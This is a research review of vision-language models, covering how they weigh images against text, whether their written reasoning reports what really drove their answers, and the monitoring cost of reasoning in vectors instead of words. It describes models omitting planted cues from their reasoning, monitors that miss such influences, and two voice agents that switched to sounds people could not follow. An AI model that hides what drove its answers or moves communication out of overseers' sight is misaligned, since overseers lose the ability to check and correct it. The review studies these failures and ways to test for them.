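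Vankadaru and DuTell's edits similarly suggest that perception limits the answer when the image is poor, but that something else limits it when the image is clear. On heavily blurred images, restoring the object that contradicted the text made models follow the image more often, by 10 to 35 percentage points. On clean images, sharpening the object or raising its contrast didn't help in any of the nine models they tested.

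The prior is the obvious candidate, and causal evidence supports it. When Vankadaru and DuTell added a few words before the statement to strengthen or weaken the expected answer, decisions in three LLaVA models shifted in the predicted direction with the image unchanged. The rise in scores on reversed audio is also consistent with a prior. But a model's habit of giving a particular answer can be mistaken for a prior about the content. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), audio models tended to label emotions "neutral" even in clips without words, where they had no transcript to follow. On yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, Vankadaru and DuTell's measure of the prior mostly captured a default "yes" or "no".

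Redundancy in training would explain why the neglected source changes from one kind of model to another. The earlier formula for the value of an image has a counterpart for instructions:

$$I(\text{action}; \text{instruction} \mid \text{camera image})$$

Once the policy has the image, the instruction adds almost no information about the right movement in LIBERO-Object, so training does little to make the policy use it. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction adds a lot. For ordinary visual questions, the image often adds little because the words already predict the answer. OpenVLA-OFT's 97% and 0% fit this account well, but Xie and Alanwar caution that the evidence is only a correlation across three groups of tasks, from two policies tested in simulation.

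They tried to test this account directly by training the base OpenVLA model on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image, one colour for each task. The square made the instruction redundant, so the account seemed to predict that the policy would learn to ignore the instruction, but it ignored the square instead. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task matching the square only 7 to 8% of the time.

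Xie and Alanwar attribute this result to the base model's existing ability to follow instructions, which left almost no training error for the square to reduce. If they are right, a model can do without one of two sources when they are redundant, and it drops the one it could not already use. The model would already have been able to use the layout in LIBERO-Object because its vision encoder represents objects and their positions, but it had not learned what a coloured square in the corner meant. They trained only a small set of added weights for 15,005 steps, so training for longer or updating more weights might have given a different result. A more direct test would be to train one policy on LIBERO-Object as it stands and another on the same tasks with the layouts shuffled, then swap the instructions for both.

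## Checking whether written reasoning reports what was seen

A model that follows a misleading sentence in the prompt can still write an explanation that mentions only the photograph. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to find out what the answer rests on. Faithful reasoning is written reasoning that reports what in fact led to the answer. With images, it can fail in three ways. Suppose a model correctly calls the green banana unripe:

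- **The text describes something that isn't in the image.** The model mentions a bright green stem, but the photograph cuts off the stem.
- **The text is accurate but did not lead to the answer.** The model writes that the skin is green, but it would have answered "unripe" whatever colour it had described.
- **The answer rested on something the text omits.** A sticker on the fruit reads "ripen at home" and decided the answer, while the text discusses only the skin.

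Comparing the text with the image can detect only the first failure. Detecting the second requires an intervention, and detecting the third requires guessing what else might have influenced the answer.

The first failure can occur even when the written reasoning is faithful in the strict sense. If the model's vectors wrongly encode a green stem and the model bases its answer on that, the text accurately reports what led to the answer, even though it misdescribes the photograph. Researchers often use "visual faithfulness" to mean agreement with the photograph, so a high score for it does not rule out the other two failures.

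### Checking each step against the image

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, check reasoning sentence by sentence, using a second vision-language model as a judge:

1. The judge writes a detailed description of the image, to have something to compare with.
2. It splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception ("the skin is green") or inference ("so the fruit is unripe").
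3. It marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image. Inference steps get no mark, because they make no direct claim about the image.

The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

Two people also labelled the reasoning for 300 questions. The labels from the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs on the type of step, but only 0.69 on faithfulness. LLaVA-NeXT's correlation on faithfulness was 0.45. Judges are evidently much better at recognising a claim about the image than at checking it.

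Uppaal and colleagues then tried to repair the reasoning. A detector looks for the first unfaithful perception step, the model rewrites that step, usually within three attempts, and the reasoning continues from the corrected text. They tested this with ThinkLite-VL-7B, a small reasoning model, on the perception benchmark MMVP:

| Detector | Unfaithful perception rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
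| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

The judge that gave the final scores, Claude 4 Sonnet, is from the same model family as the detector in the second row, and errors that both miss aren't counted. The Qwen detector did nearly as well, which suggests that the shared family explains little of the improvement. Accuracy rose with one detector and fell with the other, although the descriptions improved by almost the same amount, so better descriptions don't reliably produce better answers.

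*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses spot-the-difference puzzles, which are hard to solve from the question alone. Lv, Feng and colleagues edited photographs to make 3,000 pairs in which objects change colour, disappear or move. For the third of the pairs that have two to five differences, the model first states how many there are. The next prompt repeats the model's number as a fact and asks it to describe the differences. GPT-4o then compares each description with the list of real differences, and the reasoning faithfulness score is the share of descriptions that match.

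GLM-4.5V had the highest score of twelve models, 58.3%, but it scored 92.5% on detecting differences. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying". That goes too far, because the two scores measure different things. The paper describes the detection score as the rate of noticing any difference at all, but it also gives a formula that measures how close the model's count is to the true one. The formula can't have produced the published figures, because it would never give a score lower than the share of exactly correct counts, and five of the twelve models have detection scores below that share. The 92.5% is therefore probably the rate of noticing that something changed, which is much easier than identifying what changed.

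GLM-4.5V scored only about 69% at naming the type of change and 70% at naming the object, so roughly two thirds of the drop from 92.5% to 58.3% had already occurred in perception. A model that notices a change without identifying it will tend to make something up when asked to describe two differences, which is the first failure. The benchmark doesn't test whether the descriptions led to any answer.

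Another part of the benchmark comes closer to testing that. For pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues asked whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. A model that says yes to both can't be basing both answers on what it saw. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones, but only because it increasingly called every pair identical, so consistent answers are weak evidence that a model is answering from what it saw.

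### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

Some models can zoom in while they reason. They choose a region of the image, and an enlarged crop of it is added to the input for the following steps. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tampered with the reasoning of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one version, they had GPT-4o insert a mistake in the text to point to a wrong option. In the other, they replaced the crops with regions that barely overlapped the originals. The models then answered from the altered reasoning.

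They also compared the region inspected with the answer given. GPT-4o, seeing only the crops, judged whether they supported the model's answer (relevance), and separately tried to answer the question from them (sufficiency). The table shows results for $V^*$ Bench, which asks about small details in large images. The last row is a model that Liu and colleagues trained themselves:

| Model | Accuracy | Change with a mistake in the text | Change with the wrong crops | Relevance | Sufficiency |
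|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | −13.1 points | −1.0 points | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4% | −8.2 points | −1.6 points | 26.2% | 41.0% |
| Their own model | 91.1% | −17.8 points | −3.7 points | 61.3% | 75.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. Swapping DeepEyes's crops changed the score by a net two questions out of 191, which supports this conclusion for the final step from reasoning to answer. But the researchers kept the text fixed when they swapped the crops. If a model had looked at a crop, written "the cart is green" and answered from that sentence, the swap would have had no effect even though the answer depended heavily on the crop. The models also still had the full image.

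The two alterations also differ in that the inserted mistake supports a wrong answer, while the wrong crop usually just contains nothing useful. A closer match would be to repaint the cart in the crop and have the model regenerate all the later text.

When a model's written reasoning is edited, its answer can follow the edit because the new text names an option. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on 50 recoloured photographs. Misleading hints had left Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only 3 correct answers. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with what it had written without the hints, it got 30 right. It got 38 right when given only the answer from that earlier attempt, and 1 when given the earlier reasoning with the answer removed. The model was mostly picking up the answer named in the text. The remaining text was often generic, so the test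 doesn't show that good visual reasoning would have been useless. Liu and colleagues' inserted mistakes also point to an option, so their results may overstate how much the models rely on reasoning in words.

DeepEyes answered 89% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o judged its crops relevant, meaning that they supported the answer, only half the time. The model must often have found the answer elsewhere, probably in the full image, and a user who took the crop as the evidence would be misled. Human labellers of the same material put relevance at 54% for DeepEyes and 37% for Pixel-Reasoner. GPT-4o was therefore too strict, particularly with Pixel-Reasoner, but by the human labels too, many crops did not support the answer.

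Liu and colleagues blame the training rewards, which encouraged using crops regardless of what they showed. Their own model received an extra reward only if a separate model could answer correctly from the crops alone, and the reward was larger if the crops were small. Without the size condition, the model learned to "zoom in" on excessively large regions, even the entire image. With the size condition, the crops became much better evidence, but swapping them still changed the score by only seven questions. On HR-Bench 4K, a second benchmark of high-resolution images, this model was less accurate than Pixel-Reasoner, at 72.4% against 76.1%.

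### Accurate text written after the answer

A model can settle on an answer and then write a correct description that did not influence that answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of 18 open models after each step and measured the probability of each answer to find out when the models settled. The models often favoured their eventual answer before the first step or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly made them more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong.

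On mathematical problems with diagrams, the versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they kept more of their reasoning, while the accuracy of the ordinary versions barely changed. So most of the ordinary versions' written reasoning contributed little to their answers.

An early answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, however. A model might detect the green skin immediately, arrive at "unripe", and then write that the skin is green. The text correctly reports what caused the answer, even though it came too late to cause the answer itself. Cutting off the text tests whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the text is true.

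Editing the image can help show whether a model's answer depends on what its written reasoning describes. For example, a model might describe a banana as green and answer "unripe", and a tester can then edit the image to make the banana yellow. If both the description and the answer change, the description at least mentioned something the answer depends on. If the description changes to "yellow" but the answer stays "unripe", the description was accurate but irrelevant to the answer.

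Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with ability, since a hard question alone may lead a model to depart from its own reasoning. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task with no correct answer and checking whether models follow rules they stated themselves. Unlike people, the models did not follow their own rules.

### What the text leaves out

To test for omissions, researchers add a cue that could influence the model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures of coloured polygons that it had already answered questions about correctly. When they added marks to the image suggesting a wrong option, the model chose that option 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning didn't mention the marks. When they also added a written hint for the same option, the model chose it 49 times,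 but only 6 of the explanations mentioned neither cue.

By the usual measure, the model had become far more open about what influenced it, but it had also made more errors. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the written hint and 6 mentioned neither cue, so 41 left out the marks. When the marks were the only cue, they had been enough to mislead the model in most cases. A tester who counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions any cue would count those 35 as faithful. The study cannot establish whether the model failed to register the marks as marks or registered them and left them out.

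Asking for more disclosure increased disclosure but did not reduce errors. On 40 of the polygon pictures, a prompt to cite evidence and acknowledge cues reduced the number of explanations that mentioned neither cue from 6 to 0, while the number of wrong choices stayed at 39.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had already found that even models trained to reason rarely mention subtle influences in the image, compared with explicit ones in the text. Newer commercial models differ in how often they mention cues. In Rahimiakbar and colleagues' small samples with both cues present, GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed option in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity but never mentioned a cue. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose the endorsed option for 20 of 42 polygons and mentioned a cue every time.

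Planted cues show only whether a model reports the influences a tester thought of. They also can't reveal steps that a model carries out in its internal vectors and never writes down.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Most of these scores come from a vision-language model acting as judge. If the judge can't see that an ostrich in the image has a third leg, it will accept reasoning in which the ostrich has two. In one example from *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026), GPT-4o accepted an answer with false information in its explanation and human annotators rejected it, but such disagreements were few.

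A judge can also read an image correctly and still misjudge answers about it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges preferred the more informative answer over the one the image supported, even when the same model read the image correctly when asked directly. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that existing judges reliably rejected a response that misdescribed the image only if its verbal reasoning was also faulty. This is a serious weakness in a judge of visual faithfulness, which has to catch false observations in otherwise sensible text.

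A judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss unfaithful steps. In ThinkLite-VL-7B's original reasoning, 8.4% of perception steps are unfaithful, so a judge that passes every step is right 91.6% of the time. Testers should therefore report separately what share of the unfaithful steps the judge catches.

Planting known errors in written reasoning is a direct way to test whether a judge model notices when the reasoning misdescribes an image. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) inserts a visual mistake into reasoning but keeps the final answer correct, so the judge can't detect the mistake from the answer. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) uses planted errors to interpret a different test, in which researchers edit the image and see whether the judge's verdict changes. If it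 doesn't, the judge may have missed the edit, or it may have perceived the edit but a language prior outweighed it. If the judge catches false statements about the original image, it can read at least that image, so a general inability to read images doesn't explain the unchanged verdict.

A second judge from another developer can expose some shared errors. In *VRIQ* (2026), people checked all 1,045 image descriptions that GPT-5.2 had judged and agreed with 92.8% of its verdicts (a kappa of 0.86). Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled the same descriptions without seeing GPT-5.2's labels. A second judge helps only where the two models make different mistakes. Visual perception is a weak point for current models from every developer, so a human check on a sample is still necessary.

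### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, studied how this training changes Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using four game-like environments, including a grid of ice with holes to avoid. They also asked the model questions about single images, such as how many holes the grid contained, and its accuracy rose by up to 11 points after training.

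Throughout training, a probe on the vision encoder's output identified the number of holes 66 to 69% of the time, with no upward trend. A probe halfway through the language model improved from 81% to 92%. Attention to image tokens also rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 times the attention received by an average token.

To test whether attention mattered, the researchers raised the untrained model's attention to image tokens in the later layers. Accuracy increased from 28.9% to 33.9% on the hole question and by 1 to 3 points on the other three tasks. This suggests that the model's vectors already contained information about the holes that it mostly did not use before training, and that attention explains part of the improvement from training. The claim that perception stayed the same is weaker, since it rests on probes for a few simple properties.

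The study did not examine written reasoning. A model that makes better use of the image has more to report, but rewarding it for winning the game does not directly reward it for reporting what it used. The zooming models show the risk of rewarding visual reasoning for its form alone, because that reward produced crops that were often irrelevant.

### Reasoning that helps a monitor anyway

One reply is that reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for oversight, because a monitor (a person or model that reads the reasoning to look for problems) needs only a clue. For example, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that when a model reasons correctly and then abruptly switches to a different answer, as some do, the switch may be a sign of an influence left out of the reasoning.

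Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested the idea. They gave models mathematical problems contained entirely in an image and added a false hint to the prompt, for example that a professor at Stanford had indicated a certain answer. Another model read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced it. Apart from a correction for cases where the model would have picked the hinted answer anyway, the monitor's score is

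$$\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), and one that flags half of all answers at random scores 0.25.

Ordinary models seldom mentioned the hint, but their short reasoning often contradicted the image. A monitor that only had to judge whether the answer relied on text or image could detect this contradiction. So the unfaithful reasoning was useful to the monitor, as we would expect if the reply is correct.

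The pattern reversed in models trained to reason. They mentioned the hint more often, so a monitor told to look for one could find it. But a monitor asked only about text or image tended to misclassify their long, fluent reasoning as actually using the image. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored about the same on the two models it was tested on. This weakens the reply, because developers mostly monitor models trained to reason, and a monitor in normal use isn't told which influence to look for.

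Doing better than chance also doesn't show that the reasoning helps, since a monitor might do as well from the answer alone. A better test would compare two monitors on the same cases, giving both the image, the question and the answer, but only one the reasoning. Neither would know what the testers planted, and both would be allowed the same number of false alarms. If, for example, the monitor with the reasoning catches 60% of the influenced answers and the other catches 35%, the reasoning is worth reading despite its gaps. The test needs separate results for influences in the image and in the text, because a monitor that catches written hints could still miss most of the marks on a picture.

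## Choosing where a model uses language

People can read a model's reasoning only because its designers chose to have it reason in words. Xie and Alanwar list four places where a designer can use language. In the banana example, the user asks about the fruit in words (input) and the model replies in words (output). Before replying, it may write "the skin is green, so the fruit is unripe" (internal medium). It may also send that sentence to a second model that plans the shopping (channel between models).

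Most current systems use words in all four places. Xie and Alanwar argue that words belong at the input and output, where people interact with the model, and that its interior doesn't need them.

A model's layers already compute with vectors, so taking language out of its internal processing can mean either of two changes. A designer can stop fitting visual tokens to a space that a language model learned from text, or let the model carry intermediate results forward as vectors instead of writing them down. The second change matters more for oversight because it removes text that a monitor could have read.

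### The argument for the boundary

Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "banana" contains no picture, but a listener who knows the word can supply one. This makes language extremely compact, but it loses details such as the exact curve of the banana the speaker had in mind.

They then give two reasons why people need such a code. First, minds are separate and can reach each other only through a noisy channel, which favours a shared set of distinct signals. Second, human speech and deliberate thought are slow. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in the 17 languages that researchers have measured, while the retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second. A model that talks to people still has to communicate with separate minds, but it isn't limited to the slow human rate. Neither reason applies between a model's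 own processing steps, so Xie and Alanwar see no need for the code there.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one token carries at most $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits. One of its internal vectors has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, so it can carry at most 65,536 bits. This extra capacity is a reason to allow vectors as an internal medium, but it doesn't show that a model would use it for anything useful.

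Xie and Alanwar concede that a model becomes harder to audit if it stops using human language internally, and they call the choice "a trade between capacity and oversight". They are stricter about communication between models, which they would let depart from human language only if a person can still audit it. In a 2025 demonstration, two voice agents confirmed that they were both AIs and then switched from English to sounds that people couldn't follow. Researchers can't tell from task scores what models pass to each other in such a code. When researchers audited an exchange of internal vectors, they found that the overall effect on one benchmark was the sum of a helpful and a harmful part, and that both changed sign in a larger model.

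### What the human evidence supports

Much of the case for keeping language at the boundary comes from research on people, but one finding fits awkwardly with the idea that the brain keeps it there. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two blues apart faster when the colours have different names. The advantage disappears if they do a verbal task at the same time, but not if they do a spatial one. The words must therefore help during the perceptual judgment itself, because a permanent change in colour vision would have survived the verbal task.

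A related earlier study reported that colour names have a stronger effect in the right visual field, which projects to the left hemisphere, where language is usually dominant. But ten versions of the experiment with 230 observers found category effects in both fields and no difference between them, and a direct replication by another group also found no difference. Xie and Alanwar therefore rely on the Russian experiment and drop the claim about hemispheres. Their argument then depends heavily on one experiment, especially as a visual-search study found no category effect at the border between green and blue in either field.

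Describing a face in words can make a witness worse at picking it out of a line-up, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In the original experiments, correct identifications fell by 22 to 25 percentage points. The effect has been replicated, but its size depends heavily on timing. The drop was 4 points across 31 laboratories where participants described the face straight after watching a video of it, and 16 points across 22 laboratories where they waited 20 minutes before describing it.

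Models show an effect that seems similar. Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost 20 points on unfamiliar squiggles when it reasoned step by step in words. But unlike the witness, who can no longer see the face, the model can still read every visual token after writing its description. The human result is therefore only an analogy and can't explain why the model failed.

The most important evidence that not all reasoning needs language comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage but can still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what others believe. Designers therefore don't have to make a model use words internally just because it needs to reason. But a network trained largely on text may not have a reasoning system that could work without words.

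These patients also learned a language before they lost it, and it may have helped them develop the abilities that survived. Xie and Alanwar's own review contains evidence for this. Nicaraguan Sign Language developed among deaf children within a few decades, and adults who learned only its early form do worse on tasks about other people's false beliefs. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people without exact number words, can match large sets of objects one to one but fail when they have to remember the quantity.

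Decisions about models are better based on evidence from models than on comparisons with the brain. V-JEPA 2, a system that learned from video and robot recordings and has no language model at its core, picked up and placed objects with 65 to 80% success. Vision encoders trained only on images can match CLIP on visual question answering, although a language model still produces the answers. Both results support the claim that useful visual representations don't require training on words. They provide less evidence about long chains of reasoning.

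### How a model can reason in vectors

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, let a model produce vectors in the middle of its answer. Each training example has a box around the part of the image that answers the question, such as the banana's skin. After a special marker, the model stops writing words, and its final-layer vector at each position becomes the input at the next. Training pushes these vectors towards the visual tokens inside the box:

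$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{words}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - v_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector the model produces at step $t$, $v_t$ is the visual token it should match, $T$ is the number of tokens in the box, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. In use there is no box, and the model produces a fixed number of vectors, such as eight, before it goes back to writing. When Li, Sun and colleagues let the model decide when to stop, it often failed to stop, and accuracy on V* fell from 81.7% to 39.8%.

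Mull-Tokens, a method from Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, adds special tokens after the question to hold visual or verbal content. In a warm-up phase, the model trains on worked solutions that mix text and pictures. The vector at each special token has to predict the next word of the solution or resemble the vision encoder's output for the next picture. The researchers then remove the worked solutions, keep 20 of the tokens and train only on final answers.

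In *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, Li, Shang and colleagues train a model without worked solutions. They add 16 tokens and, for the first part of training, block the question and answer from attending to the image. Visual information can then reach the answer only through the new tokens, so the model has to learn to put useful visual information in them. In the second part, they restore normal attention.

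A mixed design keeps some of the reasoning in words. In *Learning Modal-Mixed Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Latent Embeddings*, Shao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the model alternate between written steps and short runs of vectors that serve as sketches.

The table compares each method with a model trained to give answers directly and with the best text-reasoning model in the same comparison:

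| Method and test | Direct answers | Text reasoning | Reasoning in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Visual Reasoning, V* | 79.1% | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| Latent Visual Reasoning, MMVP | 65.7% | 54.3% | 71.7% |
| Mull-Tokens, average of four benchmarks | 50.9% | 48.9% | 53.9% |
| Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning, SAT (spatial questions) | 58.3% | 62.9% | 85.6% |
| Mixed words and sketches, average of seven tests | – | 25.0% | 26.7% |

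Some of the gains over text reasoning look large, but some of the text-reasoning models are weak baselines. One that Li, Sun and colleagues included scored 36.1% on V*, less than half the score of the model it started from, so something besides reasoning in words probably lowered its score. The comparison with direct answers is fairer because both models trained on the same questions, and it shows gains of 2.6 and 6 points.

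The other scores in the SAT row come from an earlier paper by a different team, and differences in training may explain part of that gap. In controlled comparisons on nine visual tasks, Li, Shang and colleagues measured average gains of 3.4 to 6.2 points over direct answers, depending on the model. The mixed design scored 26.7%, only 2.4 points above its starting model, and further reinforcement learning lowered its score to 25.7%.

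### Whether the vectors do any work

A higher score doesn't show that the model reasons in its vectors, because the extra training might have improved the model in some other way. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested this on four such methods. They replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model and benchmark, at least one of these replacements left accuracy within 2 points of normal. On a set of spatial tasks, the Latent Visual Reasoning model improved from 68% with its own vectors to 73% without any.

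Replacing a model's vectors with zeros or skipping them has the same weakness as attention knockouts, because the model might fall back on the image when its vectors are missing. Swapping in vectors from an unrelated image is a better test because they supply a competing signal, but this rarely hurts performance either. On questions like those in its training data, the Latent Visual Reasoning model scored 73% with either its own vectors or the wrong image's.

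Viveiros and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. The vectors come from pictures that are mostly crops of the original image, so they add no information the model couldn't get from the image directly. Similarly, the robot policy never learned to use a coloured square because it could already follow the instruction. When the researchers hid the relevant region in the main image, so that it was available only through the vectors, a newly trained model did use them. It scored 75% with the right vectors and about 60% with uninformative ones.

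They also built a puzzle in which the model has to apply a rotation to a Tetris-like shape and choose the result from four options. A trained model got 86% right when it was given vectors computed from a picture of the rotation, but only 33% when it produced the vectors itself. That is about the same as a model trained with empty placeholder tokens (34%). The model had learned to use the vectors it was given, but not to produce useful ones.

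Its own vectors were nearly all alike, and the off-the-shelf models had much the same problem, so these models were using little of a vector's theoretical capacity. In the Latent Visual Reasoning model, vectors from different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.22 for the image regions they were supposed to reproduce.

Li, Shang and colleagues have better evidence that their tokens matter. Removing them lowered accuracy at locating objects from 83.6% to 76.2%, while removing similar tokens from a model trained without the blocking phase changed nothing. When image information could reach the answer only through the tokens, the first model still scored 70.5%, while the second scored 43.4%, no better than guessing. The first model's tokens therefore contain enough information to answer many questions. Swapping in tokens from a different image would show how much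 the model relies on them when it also has direct access to the image.

For Mull-Tokens, the main evidence comes from varying the warm-up. Without it, the average score was 48.5%, below the 50.9% for direct answers, so extra tokens alone don't help. A warm-up on text alone raised the average to 51.9%, and adding pictures raised it to 53.9%. The content of the warm-up evidently matters, but the warm-up may have changed the rest of the model as well as the tokens.

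### What an inspector can still read

Latent Visual Reasoning trains each vector to resemble a particular part of the image, so an inspector could try to interpret a vector by finding its closest match. Viveiros and colleagues tried a version of this with 300 questions and found that the vectors were too similar to one another for the matches to reveal much. When they compared the model's vectors for each question with those of the correct regions for all 300, the right region was among the ten closest matches only 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance.

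In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the vectors that a model called Monet had produced for some photographs and asked 30 further questions about the same regions. The model got 77% right with the image, but when given the vectors and no image, it did worse than guessing from the text of the questions.

Attention maps make the tokens in Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning partly interpretable by showing which parts of the image the tokens draw on. In the published examples, attention concentrates on the cows that the model has to count or the motorcycle handle that it has to match. The maps don't show what information the tokens carry from those regions, and attention can mislead, as it did in Chameleon, so testing for particular content would require probes or lenses.

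Nobody can decode Mull-Tokens directly, but the model can write an explanation after them. Average accuracy with this combination was 51.1%, between ordinary text reasoning and Mull-Tokens alone. Ray and colleagues say the combination makes the reasoning interpretable, but they had no reliable way to evaluate the explanations and reported only answer accuracy. The model may already have computed its answer in the Mull-Tokens, so the explanation needs the same faithfulness tests as any other written reasoning.

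In the mixed design, an inspector can read the written steps around each sketch. Those steps may say what the sketch is for, such as "rotate the shape to the left". But the inspector needs access to the vectors to check whether the sketch shows a shape rotated to the left.

### The case for keeping words inside

Xie and Alanwar cite the philosopher Rothschild, who draws the opposite lesson from the same language models. Rothschild argues that their success at inference shows how much of thought language itself can support. One can accept this and still want a model to use vectors internally, since it may learn to reason from text without reasoning in words. But Rothschild's view weakens the argument from aphasia. If language can support so much thought, the fact that some people reason without it is not a reason to remove it from a system that reasons well with it.

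Written reasoning helps a model hold and combine intermediate results, and words seem to help people do the same. In the studies Xie and Alanwar review, the Pirahã, who lack words for exact numbers, lost track of quantities they had to remember. Disoriented adults who had to repeat speech continuously couldn't combine the shape of a room with the colour of a wall to find their bearings, though clapping a rhythm didn't interfere. The comparison with models is again an analogy, but it bears more directly on where a model should use language than the evidence from aphasia does.

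There is also direct evidence for using words in models. Li, Chen and colleagues took Monet's training data, replaced each intermediate picture with a written description, and filtered out poor examples. The resulting model took about as long to answer as Monet and scored 85.9% on V*, compared with 83.3% for Monet and 79.6% for Monet trained on the same filtered examples. Some of the advantage does not come from the descriptions, because a version with a placeholder instead of each description reached 82.7%. On another benchmark, HR-Bench 4K, that version did as well as the full one.

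They also altered the written descriptions, and accuracy on V* fell to 22.5%, whereas making all of Monet's vectors identical had changed Monet's score by only half a point. They conclude that text has a much stronger causal effect on the answer. Text probably does have the stronger effect, but the two tests differ, because they gave Monet uninformative vectors but had another model rewrite the descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion.

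The strongest reason to keep words in a model's intermediate reasoning is oversight. A model computes each word in a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more successive steps than those layers allow, some intermediate results have to pass through the words the model writes, where a monitor might detect them. Feeding a final-layer vector back as the next input, as Latent Visual Reasoning does, removes that constraint. Mull-Tokens and Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning don't remove it, because the model processes all their special tokens in a single pass. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't let it take more successive steps without writing words, so these methods should raise less concern about oversight.

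According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems monitorable are already weakening.

One reply is that the words inside a model were never a full record. Word directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors, and written reasoning often omits what decided the answer. Xie and Alanwar add that people also explain their choices with reasons that didn't cause them, and conclude that auditability is a matter of degree.

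The reply is correct about completeness, but it doesn't show that we would lose little by giving up the words. Anyone can search an incomplete text for clues and compare it with the image and the answer, while reading vectors requires access to the model's internals and a method that works on that model.

How much auditability a designer gives up by using vectors depends on whether the vectors work. The four models that Viveiros and colleagues tested largely ignore their vectors, so little of their reasoning is hidden there, but they also gain little from them. The loss grows when vectors start to supply information found in neither the image nor the text, such as the rotated shape in the Tetris puzzle. Better training data would therefore make these methods both more accurate and harder to audit.

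A designer could measure this tradeoff in advance by training two versions of a model on the same questions, one to reason in words and one in vectors, and giving both the same misleading cues. A monitor would then try to catch the answers influenced by the cues, using whatever each version makes available, including the output of any lens. If the vector version is 3 points more accurate but the monitor catches half as many of the misled answers, the designer can decide whether the added accuracy justifies the weaker monitoring for the task at hand.

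## Running the tests on a system in use

A hospital that uses a commercial model to help read X-rays can't retrain it and usually can't inspect its internals. Its staff can send images and questions and read the answers. Most of the tests described so far come from researchers who had a model's weights on their own computers. The hospital needs to know which of these tests it can run, and how much results from open models apply to the system it uses.

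### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the tester can do | Claim this is enough to test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Change the image or prompt and read the answer | The answer depends on the image; how often image or text wins |
| Queries with raw written reasoning | Plant a cue and see whether the reasoning mentions it | The reasoning leaves out or misdescribes something |
| Output probabilities | Detect shifts too small to change the answer | How much weight each source gets |
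| Activations, read-only | Apply lenses and probes | Visual content can be read in words |
| Weights, or tools for altering activations | Run patching and knockouts | The route from image to answer can be traced |
| Training data | Search for test cases, captions and redundant cues | None of the claims directly, but it can explain the results |

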